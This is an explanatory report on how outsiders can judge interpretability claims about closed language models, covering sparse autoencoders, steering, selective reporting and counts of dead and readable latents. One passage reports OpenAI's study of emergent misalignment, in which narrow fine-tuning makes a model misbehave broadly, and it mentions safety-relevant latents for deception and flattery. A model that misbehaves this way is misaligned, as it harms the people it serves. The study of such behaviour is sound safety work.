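# Selective reporting and disclosure standards for interpretability claims about proprietary AI models

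## What developers measure inside a closed model and why outsiders cannot repeat it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, determine how one layer's activations are turned into the next layer's. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, record its activations and study them. With a closed model, only the developer and people it gives access to can do this.

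Developers of closed models still publish findings about their models' internals in research papers, incident reports and system cards (documents released with a model that describe its testing and risks). Outside readers cannot rerun the measurements and have to judge them by what the developer chose to report. In a well-known case from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described a unit in Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model, that activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers forced the unit to a very high value, the model started to identify itself as the bridge.

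### Why a concept may not sit in one unit

Some neurons, the individual units that make up a layer, respond to one recognisable concept, but many seem to respond to several unrelated ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation, which it calls superposition. A network can hold more concepts than it has units if each concept gets a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many units, and the directions overlap a little. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, activity along one looks like faint activity along its neighbours. This interference stays low as long as most concepts are absent most of the time.

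Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When all five concepts were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, they stored four, in opposed pairs. At 90 percent, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of the directions they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 percent of those directions, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

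Later work has challenged superposition. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as learned directions do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples and estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function (a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation). At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. If such results hold for the largest closed models, there is less reason to train a second network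 to untangle the first. But many of the findings outsiders have to judge already rely on a second network.

### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

The second network is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the few nonzero ones. Each entry in the list is called a latent, and the full set of latents is the SAE's dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

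Their formulas are easier to read in a lighter notation. Write the activation as $\mathbf{x}$, a list of $D$ numbers, and let the dictionary have $F$ latents. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes $a_i$, the activity of latent $i$:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a list of $D$ learned weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The offset $c_i$ is one more learned number, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation:

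$$\mathbf{r} = a_1 \mathbf{d}_1 + a_2 \mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_F \mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}$$

The result $\mathbf{r}$ is the rebuilt activation, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to it, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned list of $D$ offsets, the same for every token. Training adjusts all of these weights and offsets to make the following loss small:

$$L = \mathrm{mean}\left[\, |\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{r}|^2 + \lambda \left( a_1 |\mathbf{d}_1| + a_2 |\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + a_F |\mathbf{d}_F| \right) \right]$$

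The mean runs over the training activations, and the vertical bars denote the length of a vector. The first term is the squared error between the original activations and the SAE's copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up each latent's activity multiplied by the length of its direction. Without that multiplication, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions to match. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Templeton and colleagues set it to 5, after rescaling the activations to a standard size.

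An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. The activation has three numbers, $\mathbf{x} = (3.0,\ 1.5,\ 0.4)$, and the dictionary has four latents. Each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, every encoder offset is −0.5, every decoder offset is zero, and $\lambda = 1$.

| Latent | Direction | Before ReLU | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Golden Gate Bridge | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
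| 2, San Francisco | (0, 1, 0) | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3, tourist attractions | (0, 0, 1) | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0 |
| 4, errors in code | (−1, 0, 0) | −3.0 − 0.5 = −3.5 | 0 |

The decoder adds 2.5 times the first direction to 1.0 times the second and gets $\mathbf{r} = (2.5,\ 1.0,\ 0)$. The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.66, the penalty is 2.5 + 1.0 = 3.5, and the loss is 4.16. A perfect copy would need activities of 3.0, 1.5 and 0.4. It would have no error, but its penalty would bring the loss to 4.9, so training favours the less accurate copy. The toy SAE underestimates both active latents, a known fault called shrinkage, and drops the weak tourism component. Real SAEs lose information in the same way. Developers usually report how much is kept as variance explained, the share of variation in the activations that the dictionary rebuilds.

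The loss does not reward latents for being understandable to people. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is only a proxy for the interpretability they wanted. "Latent" and "feature" therefore need separate definitions. A latent is any unit of the dictionary, and a feature is a latent or direction that researchers say stands for a nameable concept. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use "latent" for the units for a similar reason. The word "feature" has never had a settled meaning. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions (any function of the input, a property that people can understand, and a property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron) and tentatively favored the last. Templeton and colleagues call every unit of the dictionary a feature, so their "34 million features"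 is a count of latents. The count includes many dead latents and does not show how many stand for anything.

### Names, steering and attribution graphs

To name a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the latent, and write down what the top passages share. For the bridge latent, number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, the passages the paper shows from the top 20 all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Weaker activations include other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments, so the name is a hypothesis that fits the strongest activations best. It raises the separate questions of how often the bridge is present when the latent activates (specificity) and how often the latent activates when the bridge is present (sensitivity). The name can also change with the dataset, which Shone and Dunlap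 list among the reasons researchers gave up on naming neurons. Templeton and colleagues searched public web text that contained none of the chat-style exchanges on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude, and they warn that this text may not show clearly what chat-related latents do.

Top texts show what a latent responds to, but not whether it affects the output. Steering tests whether it does. The researchers split the activation into the part that the SAE rebuilt and the part it missed, set one latent to a chosen value in the rebuilt part, added the missed part back unchanged, and ran the remaining layers. In the toy case, suppose 2.5 is the highest activity latent 1 ever reached. Clamping it to ten times that maximum changes the activation from (3.0, 1.5, 0.4) to (25.5, 1.5, 0.4). When Templeton and colleagues did this to the bridge feature at every token, the model described itself as a bridge.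 Clamping a second feature, for errors in code, to a high value made the model report an error in a correct program. Clamping it to a negative value made the model give the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug.

This is good evidence that a feature *can* drive behaviour, but weaker evidence of what the feature does in normal use, because interesting results typically required values outside the range the researchers had observed. Values as extreme as a hundred times the observed maximum typically made the model produce nonsense. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a note on predicting which features will steer behaviour, which suggests that some do not.

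An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing one output for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as two steps, finding the features and then describing how they interact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to another closed Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a question about which city the Golden Gate Bridge stands in, a graph might have an arrow from the bridge feature to a San Francisco feature, and another from there to the answer. The arrows matter because a feature's activity is a poor guide to its influence. When Templeton and colleagues switched off each active feature in turn on two prompts, the correlation between how active a feature was and how much its removal changed the output was only 0.12. A different question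 about the same bridge would need a new graph, because each graph covers only one prompt.

### What stays with the developer

To repeat any of this on Claude 3 Sonnet, an outsider would need the weights, the activations, the dictionary and, for some questions, the training text. The training text matters because a concept's chance of getting its own latent depends closely on how often it occurs there. Customer access is of little help, since a customer can send the model a passage about the bridge and read the reply but cannot see or clamp the activations. Outsiders also lack the learned numbers that go into the public SAE formulas. They could train a new SAE on an open model, but the results would be about that model rather than Sonnet. The display texts came from two research datasets, The Pile and Common Crawl, so outsiders can get much of the same text, but they cannot run it through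 Sonnet to record the activations.

Anthropic says it keeps the model proprietary for reasons of safety and competition. For the same reasons, the paper omits the model's size, leaves the units off certain plots and uses a simplified tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Outsiders can examine only the paper, with its figures and sample transcripts, and in this case a feature browser. In the web version, Templeton and colleagues link each feature's number to a larger, random sample of the texts that activate it. This is more than many developers offer, but every text in the sample comes from Anthropic's own run.

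Outsiders can repeat a developer's measurements when a model's weights are open, as the dispute over neurons showed. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, was published on 10 November 2026. It reported that an open model from the Qwen family could do without about 92 percent of certain neurons on each token while its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Within eighteen days, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, had measured the same thing on 23 open models without needing to ask Goodfire for anything. The share of neurons a model needs did fall with size in the four families of conventional models tested, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Google's Gemma 3. But the number of neurons needed rose, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Outsiders cannot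 run this check on closed models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thought it fair to expect that some of the work carries over to the labs' own models, but regretted that outsiders have no idea whether it does.

### Selective reporting, error and fraud

The choice of which results to publish matters more than usual when nobody else can rerun the experiment. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. Catalog of Bias' *Reporting biases* collects the standard definitions, including one from the Cochrane Handbook, a manual for reviewing medical evidence. In that definition, the bias arises when the "nature and direction of results" influence whether findings are made public. For interpretability, it is enough to define selective reporting more narrowly, as publishing results chosen for how they came out without saying what they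 were chosen from.

No paper can print 34 million latents, so every paper shows a selection. Suppose a team clamps fifty features, ten of them change the output as expected, and the paper shows only those ten. Readers can work out the 20 percent success rate only if the paper also states that fifty were tested. Without that number, the ten transcripts, though genuine, make the method look as if it always works.

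If a bug attached another latent's texts to the bridge latent, the finding would be wrong, but this would be an error, because nobody would have picked the finding for its result. *Bestiary of Questionable Research Practices in Psychology* (Nagy, Hergert and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for a wider set of practices, which biomedicine usually calls selective reporting. Its agreed definition covers practices likely to produce misleading conclusions, typically in the researcher's interest, and excludes fraud and random mistakes such as accidental data loss. These practices are common among honest people. In one survey the paper cites, of 2,155 American psychologists, the share who admitted to each of ten such practices ranged from 1.7 to 66.5 percent, though a German survey with less ambiguous questions found considerably lower rates.

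Inventing a transcript would be fraud, and so would deleting the failures from a table that claims to show all fifty trials, so omission can amount to fraud. The US government's definitions come from a Department of Health and Human Services rule, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Research misconduct* (2024) defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. Its entry on falsification, *Falsification* (2024), includes omitting results "such that the research is not accurately represented in the research record". The rule is for public health research, not an AI company's study of its own model, but the same test is useful there. Applying it requires facts about the full record that an outsider to a closed model seldom has. A reader can often establish that a paper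 gives no denominator, but usually can't find out why, and the charge of selective reporting does not depend on knowing the reason.

### The order of the checks

The checks go in an order, because each needs the answer to the one before.

1. What is the claim? "One latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and can change the output" is a much smaller claim than "we can see what the model is thinking", and it needs much less evidence.
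2. How did the examples get into the paper, and out of how many?
3. What share of the model's internals does the method explain? This takes in how many latents are alive and readable, what the automated scores for their descriptions are worth, and how much of the activation the dictionary rebuilds.
4. How often does the method fail on the cases the researchers tried?
5. Which results are missing, such as failed attempts at steering or a comparison with a simpler method?

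A reader has to find what a developer left out before judging whether the developer had a fair reason to withhold it.

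## Sorting the claims and asking how the examples were chosen

A developer who has found the bridge feature can use it to support five claims that differ widely in scope. The first check is to identify which claim a given sentence makes. How the examples were chosen matters a great deal for some of these claims and hardly at all for others.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge | One latent, with texts from its weak activations as well as its strong ones |
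| Prevalence | Most latents are as clear as the bridge latent | A random sample of latents, a rule for what counts as clear, and the share that pass |
| Causation | The bridge feature makes the model talk about the bridge | Experiments that raise the feature and remove it, at values that occur in normal use |
| Completeness | The dictionary has a feature for every landmark the model knows | A list of landmarks from outside the dictionary, and the share that have a feature |
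| Generality | Other language models have such a feature too | The same measurement on other models, and a statement of what has to match |

If one latent really does respond to the bridge, that is enough to support an existence claim, however many dull latents the researchers passed over to find it. But examples chosen for their clarity can't support a prevalence claim, because they don't show how common clear examples are.

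Steering supports the weaker causal claim, that the bridge feature *can* change the output. To support the stronger claim, that the model relies on the feature in ordinary conversation, researchers have to remove it where it is naturally active and check whether the model gets worse at talking about the bridge. To test a claim of completeness, they have to start with a list of concepts and look for each one in the dictionary, because naming the features already there can't reveal a missing concept.

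A generality claim has to specify what matches. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five possibilities: a component in another model might do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit in the same position, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of weights. Trott tested timing and position for attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, focusing on heads that attend to the previous token. The test used four sizes of the open Pythia models, with nine copies of each size trained from different random starting points. The heads appeared at about the same time in nearly all the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied much more. So even very similar models can share a mechanism in one respect but not another,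 and Claude 3 Sonnet differs from another company's model far more than these models differ from each other.

### The claims in the Claude 3 Sonnet paper

Templeton and colleagues first present four features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They chose these because they have straightforward interpretations, which make automated grading more reliable, and they write that the four are "not intended to be a representative example". They say their aim at that point is only to show that interpretable features exist, so this is an existence claim and is accurately labeled as one.

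The list of key results at the front of the paper has no such label. It begins "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" and goes on to call the features "highly abstract". Neither statement has a quantifier. A reader can take the first to mean that *some* latents are interpretable or that latents *generally* are, but the four examples support only the weaker reading. The statement also refers to "large models" in the plural, although the paper's dictionaries come from one layer of one large model. A reader can therefore take it as an existence claim, a prevalence claim or a generality claim.

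Templeton and colleagues do have some evidence on prevalence. They compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. Random choice is the right design, but the result only shows how features compare with neurons. The neurons they inspected by eye typically responded to several unrelated things, so a feature could be more interpretable than a neuron and still be fairly unclear. They have less evidence for "highly abstract". They suspect that more abstract features work across many programming languages, but so far report only one concrete example, the code-error feature. For human languages, the test they present uses the bridge feature again, which was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language they show.

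The causal evidence comes mostly from steering, with some from tests that switched features off. One of those tests used a prompt asking for the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. The features that mattered most represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which looks like a chain of reasoning. Templeton and colleagues call this "a somewhat cherry-picked example". On some other prompts, the method mainly found features tied to the output or to surface details of the input. The admission is unusual and useful, but they don't say how many prompts they tried, so a reader can't calculate a success rate.

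Selection also affects Templeton and colleagues' comparison of feature steering with a simpler method, which takes the average activation on a few texts about a concept, subtracts the average on contrasting texts, and adds the difference to the model's activations. They chose seven cases in which steering with a feature had already worked. The simpler method worked in two and failed in five. But this choice of cases guaranteed that the feature method would succeed in all seven, and choosing cases in which the simpler method had worked might have favoured that method instead. Templeton and colleagues disclose how they chose the seven and leave a rigorous comparison to later work. The result supports the narrow claim that features sometimes succeed where a few-example method fails.

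*Scaling Monosemanticity* states that the set of features it found is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them, and they think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in the model.

### The arithmetic of a gallery

The largest of the three dictionaries has about 12 million live latents. If only 1 in 1,000 of them responded to one nameable concept and little else, there would still be about 12,000 such latents, enough to fill 120 galleries of 100 examples each.

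| True share of clean latents | Clean latents available | Clean ones in a chosen gallery of 100 | Clean ones expected in a random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1,200,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 90% | 10,800,000 | 100 | 90 |

The gallery looks the same in every row, so it should not raise a reader's estimate of the share of clean latents from 0.1 percent towards 90 percent. It shows only that at least 100 of the 12 million latents are clean, or 1 in 120,000. A bigger gallery would barely help, since even 10,000 perfect examples would be compatible with the top row.

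A random sample of the same size, 100 latents, would show roughly what share of all the latents are clean. If the true share were 0.1 percent, the sample would have only about a 10 percent chance of containing even one clean latent. If 90 of the 100 were clean, the true share would very probably be between about 83 and 94 percent.

The size of the search also matters. A team that filled its gallery after looking at 110 latents in no particular order would have strong evidence that such latents are common. Templeton and colleagues had too many latents to inspect, so they searched for particular concepts. They gave the model a prompt about a concept, looked at the most active latents, and often kept only those that were active on several related prompts and inactive on contrasting ones. Machine-written labels helped them see what each latent might stand for. This search method is sensible,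 but it favours latents that are easy to name. The team used such methods to assemble an appendix of about ninety latents potentially relevant to safety, with subjects from smallpox to flattery. The appendix shows that latents with those labels exist, but not how many others are hard to label.

### Can an auditor detect cherry-picking?

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), working in a neighbouring field, try to define cherry-picking exactly and then detect it in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would reverse a model's decision, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher". Many different changes would usually reverse the decision, so a lender can choose which one to tell the applicant about.

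Their definition has two ingredients. The admissible set, $E(x)$, contains every explanation that the provider's models and methods can produce for case $x$. The utility, $u(x,e)$, scores how good each explanation $e$ is. Sorting the set from best to worst, with a fixed rule for ties, gives each explanation a rank, and then

$$e \text{ is cherry-picked if } \mathrm{rank}_x(e) > 1.$$

In one of their examples, the model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. It would have accepted her if she were a man with an income of €28,000 (two changes), or if she were 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000 (three changes). If the lender's rule is to report the explanation with the fewest changes, the one that mentions gender ranks first, and reporting the three-change explanation instead is cherry-picking.

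The lender can get around this through what Hinns and colleagues call omittance. After looking at all the options, it can announce a different rule, such as the smallest overall distance once every feature is on a common scale. Under that rule, the explanation without gender narrowly ranks first, and the report shows no sign of a problem. Distance is a respectable rule, but the lender is wrong to choose it after seeing the results.

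Hinns and colleagues tested whether an outside auditor could detect cherry-picked explanations, using a standard dataset of personal records, a common type of prediction model and a program that generates explanations partly at random. Honest runs could change any feature, while cherry-picking runs could not change the sensitive ones. They repeated both with 50 random seeds for the model and 50 for the explanation program, 200 runs in all, and averaged each run over the same 500 cases. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the cherry-picking run scored better on the number of features changed, despite having fewer options. The program stops at the first change that works, so a smaller search space sometimes leads it to an answer that changes fewer features. On closeness and plausibility too, the choice of seed often made more difference than the cherry-picking did, so the usual quality scores could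 not distinguish cherry-picking runs from honest ones.

Access to the code was of limited help. In one test, the provider disclosed its whole procedure and claimed to prefer explanations with the fewest changes. The first ten cases revealed no cherry-picking, but eight of the first hundred did. A single better explanation proves cherry-picking, while ruling it out requires searching the entire set of admissible explanations. An auditor who reproduces the reported run can confirm that the stated procedure could have produced it, but learns nothing about the runs the provider left out.

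Part of this also applies to features. Readers see only the features the developer selected from the full dictionary, and the developer can decide on a reason for the selection after making it. High scores on the published examples don't rule out selective reporting, because features chosen for clarity will score well on clarity.

The definition of cherry-picking needs adjusting for features. If the stated rule is "we show the clearest features", a gallery of the clearest features is not cherry-picked, since every item ranks near the top. The gallery becomes misleading when the surrounding text describes the items as typical. The test for features is whether the rule used to pick the examples matches the claim they are meant to support.

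Features also have an advantage over loan explanations because a dictionary is a finite, numbered list. A developer can draw latents at random and publish every one drawn, and anyone with access to the list can check the draw. Random sampling doesn't address the choices made before the dictionary existed, such as the layer, the training settings and the number of dictionaries. The examples in the Sonnet paper come from all three of its dictionaries, and a strict reader would want a rule for which dictionary supplied which example.

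### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before the Sonnet paper appeared, the researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. The prediction-market site Manifold reproduces the list in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. On the day the paper came out, Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, scored it against his predictions.

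| Prediction | Probability | Happened, in Casper's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates SAE units and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| Steering with hand-picked units | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE that beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| A model run through its SAE does badly on unfamiliar inputs, which could remove hidden abilities | 20% | No |
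| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data, competitively with other methods | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| Spotting unusual inputs by how badly the SAE rebuilds them | 15% | No |
| Training the model against disturbances to its SAE latents | 10% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits to the model that nobody hand-picked | 5% | No |

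The items that happened were exactly the ones Casper had thought likely. Casper still concluded that the paper had "underperformed my expectations", with a score of −0.74. Casper's probabilities add up to 3.74 expected items, and three happened. The score is a weak basis for the verdict because the shortfall is less than one item and Casper was the only judge.

Casper's underlying criticism does not depend on the score. Casper called the experiments brilliant but described the paper as one more collection of illustrative examples and "cherry-picked proofs of concept" that did not show SAEs beating existing tools at a practical task. Casper also accused Anthropic of motte-and-bailey claims, meaning bold statements whose defenders retreat to a modest version when challenged, and cited the line about interpretable features for large models as an example. In this report's terms, the bold version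 is a prevalence or generality claim and the modest version is an existence claim. Casper also wondered whether "safety washing" explained the research agenda better than practical safety work did, but neither the predictions nor the paper can establish that motive.

One reader of the post objected that it matters whether the technique works on large models at all, and that independent researchers could run some of the experiments Casper wanted but not the scaling experiment. Another pointed out that Anthropic had been open about the limits. The paper has a section on the difficulty of evaluating features, and Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, had told the *New York Times* that many challenges lay ahead. This reader argued that if the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told governments that the black-box problem was solved, the error was the firm's. Casper accepted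 most of these points but thought that unqualified headline claims contribute to such misreadings, and that it was reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively.

The scaling reply is a good defence of the experiment. Showing that an SAE yields some interpretable features in a production model is an existence result, and only Anthropic could have produced it for Sonnet. But only Anthropic can report how many examples the team tried, too, so the reply is a poor reason for leaving that number out.

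The reply about stated limits is only partly right. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge missing features, an imperfect training objective and many other limitations, but not how they selected their examples. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted this omission at the time in a mostly admiring review, *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024), which asked how far the results were a demonstration and how far they were typical. Mowshowitz also saw no sign that the team had taken random live features and consistently worked out what they were. The comparison with 100 random neurons partly addresses this, though it gives a ranking rather than a success rate.

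Manifold's users then bet on whether anyone would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten items within a year, on a model about as good as Sonnet. The market resolved to "no" in June 2025. The person who ran it presumed that nobody had done so and gave objectors a few days to argue otherwise, so the outcome is weak evidence. It also doesn't show how many of the ten items anyone did achieve.

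### Causal claims and the assumptions behind them

Even an honestly chosen steering result does not prove a causal claim by itself. The claim also depends on what economists call identification assumptions, the conditions under which a change in the output shows that the claimed mechanism produced it. Lin and Liu (2026) name four for SAEs in *Position*: the dictionary recovers the model's own units rather than one arbitrary way of dividing its activations, each feature is indivisible, each stands for a single concept, and together they capture everything causally relevant.

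Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in the smallest of the Sonnet dictionaries, which split into two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. If steering the single feature makes the model talk about San Francisco, it is unclear whether the model uses that feature or several finer ones that the small dictionary combined. Lin and Liu also recall a study of a related technique, in which researchers got the behaviour they expected by changing the activation along what seemed to be the right direction, then got the same behaviour by changing it along a perpendicular direction.

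Lin and Liu looked for such assumptions in ten well-known interpretability papers, including the Sonnet paper. None had a section devoted to them, though six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have shown an assumption was false, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a measure of success, such as the effect of an intervention, as if it settled the causal question, and three more came close to doing so. Based on these findings, Lin and Liu propose a disclosure norm for causal claims.

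Lin and Liu chose those ten papers deliberately rather than at random, and one person coded them, so the counts are not estimates for the field. In a larger follow-up, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section in any of them. However, they worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, which would not show a section in the body of a paper. They were almost certain to find none, so the follow-up adds little to the evidence from the first ten papers.

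The coders also disagreed often. They agreed 57 percent of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.43 on whether a paper substituted a success measure for the assumptions, and the number of papers that did so was 19 or 26 of the 30, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. They reasonably describe that range as a pattern rather than a precise estimate.

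Their entry for the Sonnet paper illustrates the difficulty. They coded it as making only an implicit causal claim and not stating its assumptions, but note that a looser rule would make the claim explicit. The abstract's statement that safety-relevant features "causally influence model outputs when manipulated" favours the looser rule. The coding of assumptions also seems a little harsh. Templeton and colleagues warn in their discussion that messy feature splitting could produce illusions, and that a feature's effects might not match the texts that activate it. Another coder could reasonably have marked these warnings as partial disclosure.

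## Counting the latents that are dead, alive and readable

When a developer announces a dictionary of 34 million features, that number is the size the team chose before training. Some of those latents never activate, and others activate on texts with nothing obvious in common. To count the usable latents, a reader has to multiply the announced size by the share of latents that are alive and by the share of live latents that a person can read. Both shares depend on choices the developer has to state.

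### Dead on which sample?

Nobody can show that a latent will never activate. Researchers can only run some text through the model and note which latents stay at zero, so "dead" always means silent on a particular sample. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens. Suppose a latent activates on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next. The chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens, and so counts as dead, is

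$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

| How often the latent activates | Counted dead over 1 million tokens | Over 10 million | Over 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per million tokens | 37% | under 0.01% | almost never |
| Once per 10 million | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| Once per 100 million | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a dictionary held equal numbers of these three kinds, its developer would report 75 percent of its latents as dead on the shortest sample, 42 percent on the middle one and 12 percent on the longest. Real text makes rare latents even easier to miss, because mentions of a topic cluster. A latent for one small town might activate fifty times in a single article and then not activate again for half a billion tokens. The kind of text also matters, since a latent that responds only to chat transcripts will look dead on encyclopedia articles.

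The first three rows below show the results of the 10-million-token rule for the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries of 2024. The last row shows the result for the dictionary that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained on GPT-4 at OpenAI, described in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, smallest | 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
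| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 14.9 million |

The largest Sonnet dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about four times as many live ones. The GPT-4 dictionary has less than half as many latents as the largest Sonnet one, but more live ones. This second comparison is rough because the two teams used different text, layers and types of SAE, but it still shows that a dictionary with a higher headline count can have fewer live latents.

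The low figure for GPT-4 comes from the training method. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent of latents die in a GPT-2 dictionary when they took no precautions. To prevent this, they started each latent's encoder weights along its decoder direction and added a second loss that trains dead latents to help predict what the live ones failed to reconstruct. That loss generally applies to latents that have not activated for 10 million tokens, the same threshold the team used to count dead latents. Training therefore pushes latents to meet the threshold for being counted as alive, and some may barely meet it. A histogram of how often the latents activate would be much more informative than the single percentage, and Gao and colleagues do publish such distributions.

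Some of the 22 million dead latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary may activate rarely rather than be useless. Under the formula, a latent that activates once in a billion tokens has a 99 percent chance of being counted dead over 10 million tokens. This matters if the concept a reader cares about, such as an unusual kind of deception, is also rare in ordinary text.

### From alive to readable

A live latent is readable if a judge can write a description that fits the texts that activate it, including those that activate it only weakly. The subtitle of *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's public announcement of the GPT-4 dictionary, refers to "16 million oft-interpretable patterns". But the announcement's list of limitations includes that many features are still hard to interpret, "with many activating with no clear pattern". The list gives no fraction, so the readable latents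 could be anywhere from a small share of the 15 million live ones to most of them.

In the technical paper, Gao and colleagues report that most latents in their dictionaries for GPT-2 small, a much weaker model, seemed interpretable even on randomly chosen activations. For GPT-4, they write that "a large fraction" of random activations do not yet fit a single concept well enough. A readable share measured on a small model or a small dictionary therefore can't be assumed to hold for a large one. The GPT-4 remark is also about activations rather than latents, and the readable share of activations can differ widely from the readable share of latents.

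Later work on closed models also gives a count of latents but describes their readability only with an adverb. In 2025 OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave much more widely. Its account describes the features of a GPT-4o dictionary as "often human-interpretable". Papernotes' *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a summary of the research, gives the dictionary's size as 2.1 million latents. The researchers concentrated on a small number whose activity rose after the fine-tuning. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes the first step as selecting the latents that differed most between the two versions of the model. That is a sensible way to look for a cause, but it doesn't show what share of the dictionary is readable.

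Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents, close to the 34 million in its Sonnet dictionary, but the two totals aren't directly comparable. For Haiku, *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates part of the model's computation instead of copying one activation. The Haiku latents are spread over the model's layers, whereas all the Sonnet latents describe a single layer.

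The two fractions multiply. If 70 percent of the live latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary were readable (an invented rate), the usable count would be

$$34\ \text{million} \times 0.35 \times 0.70 \approx 8.3\ \text{million}$$

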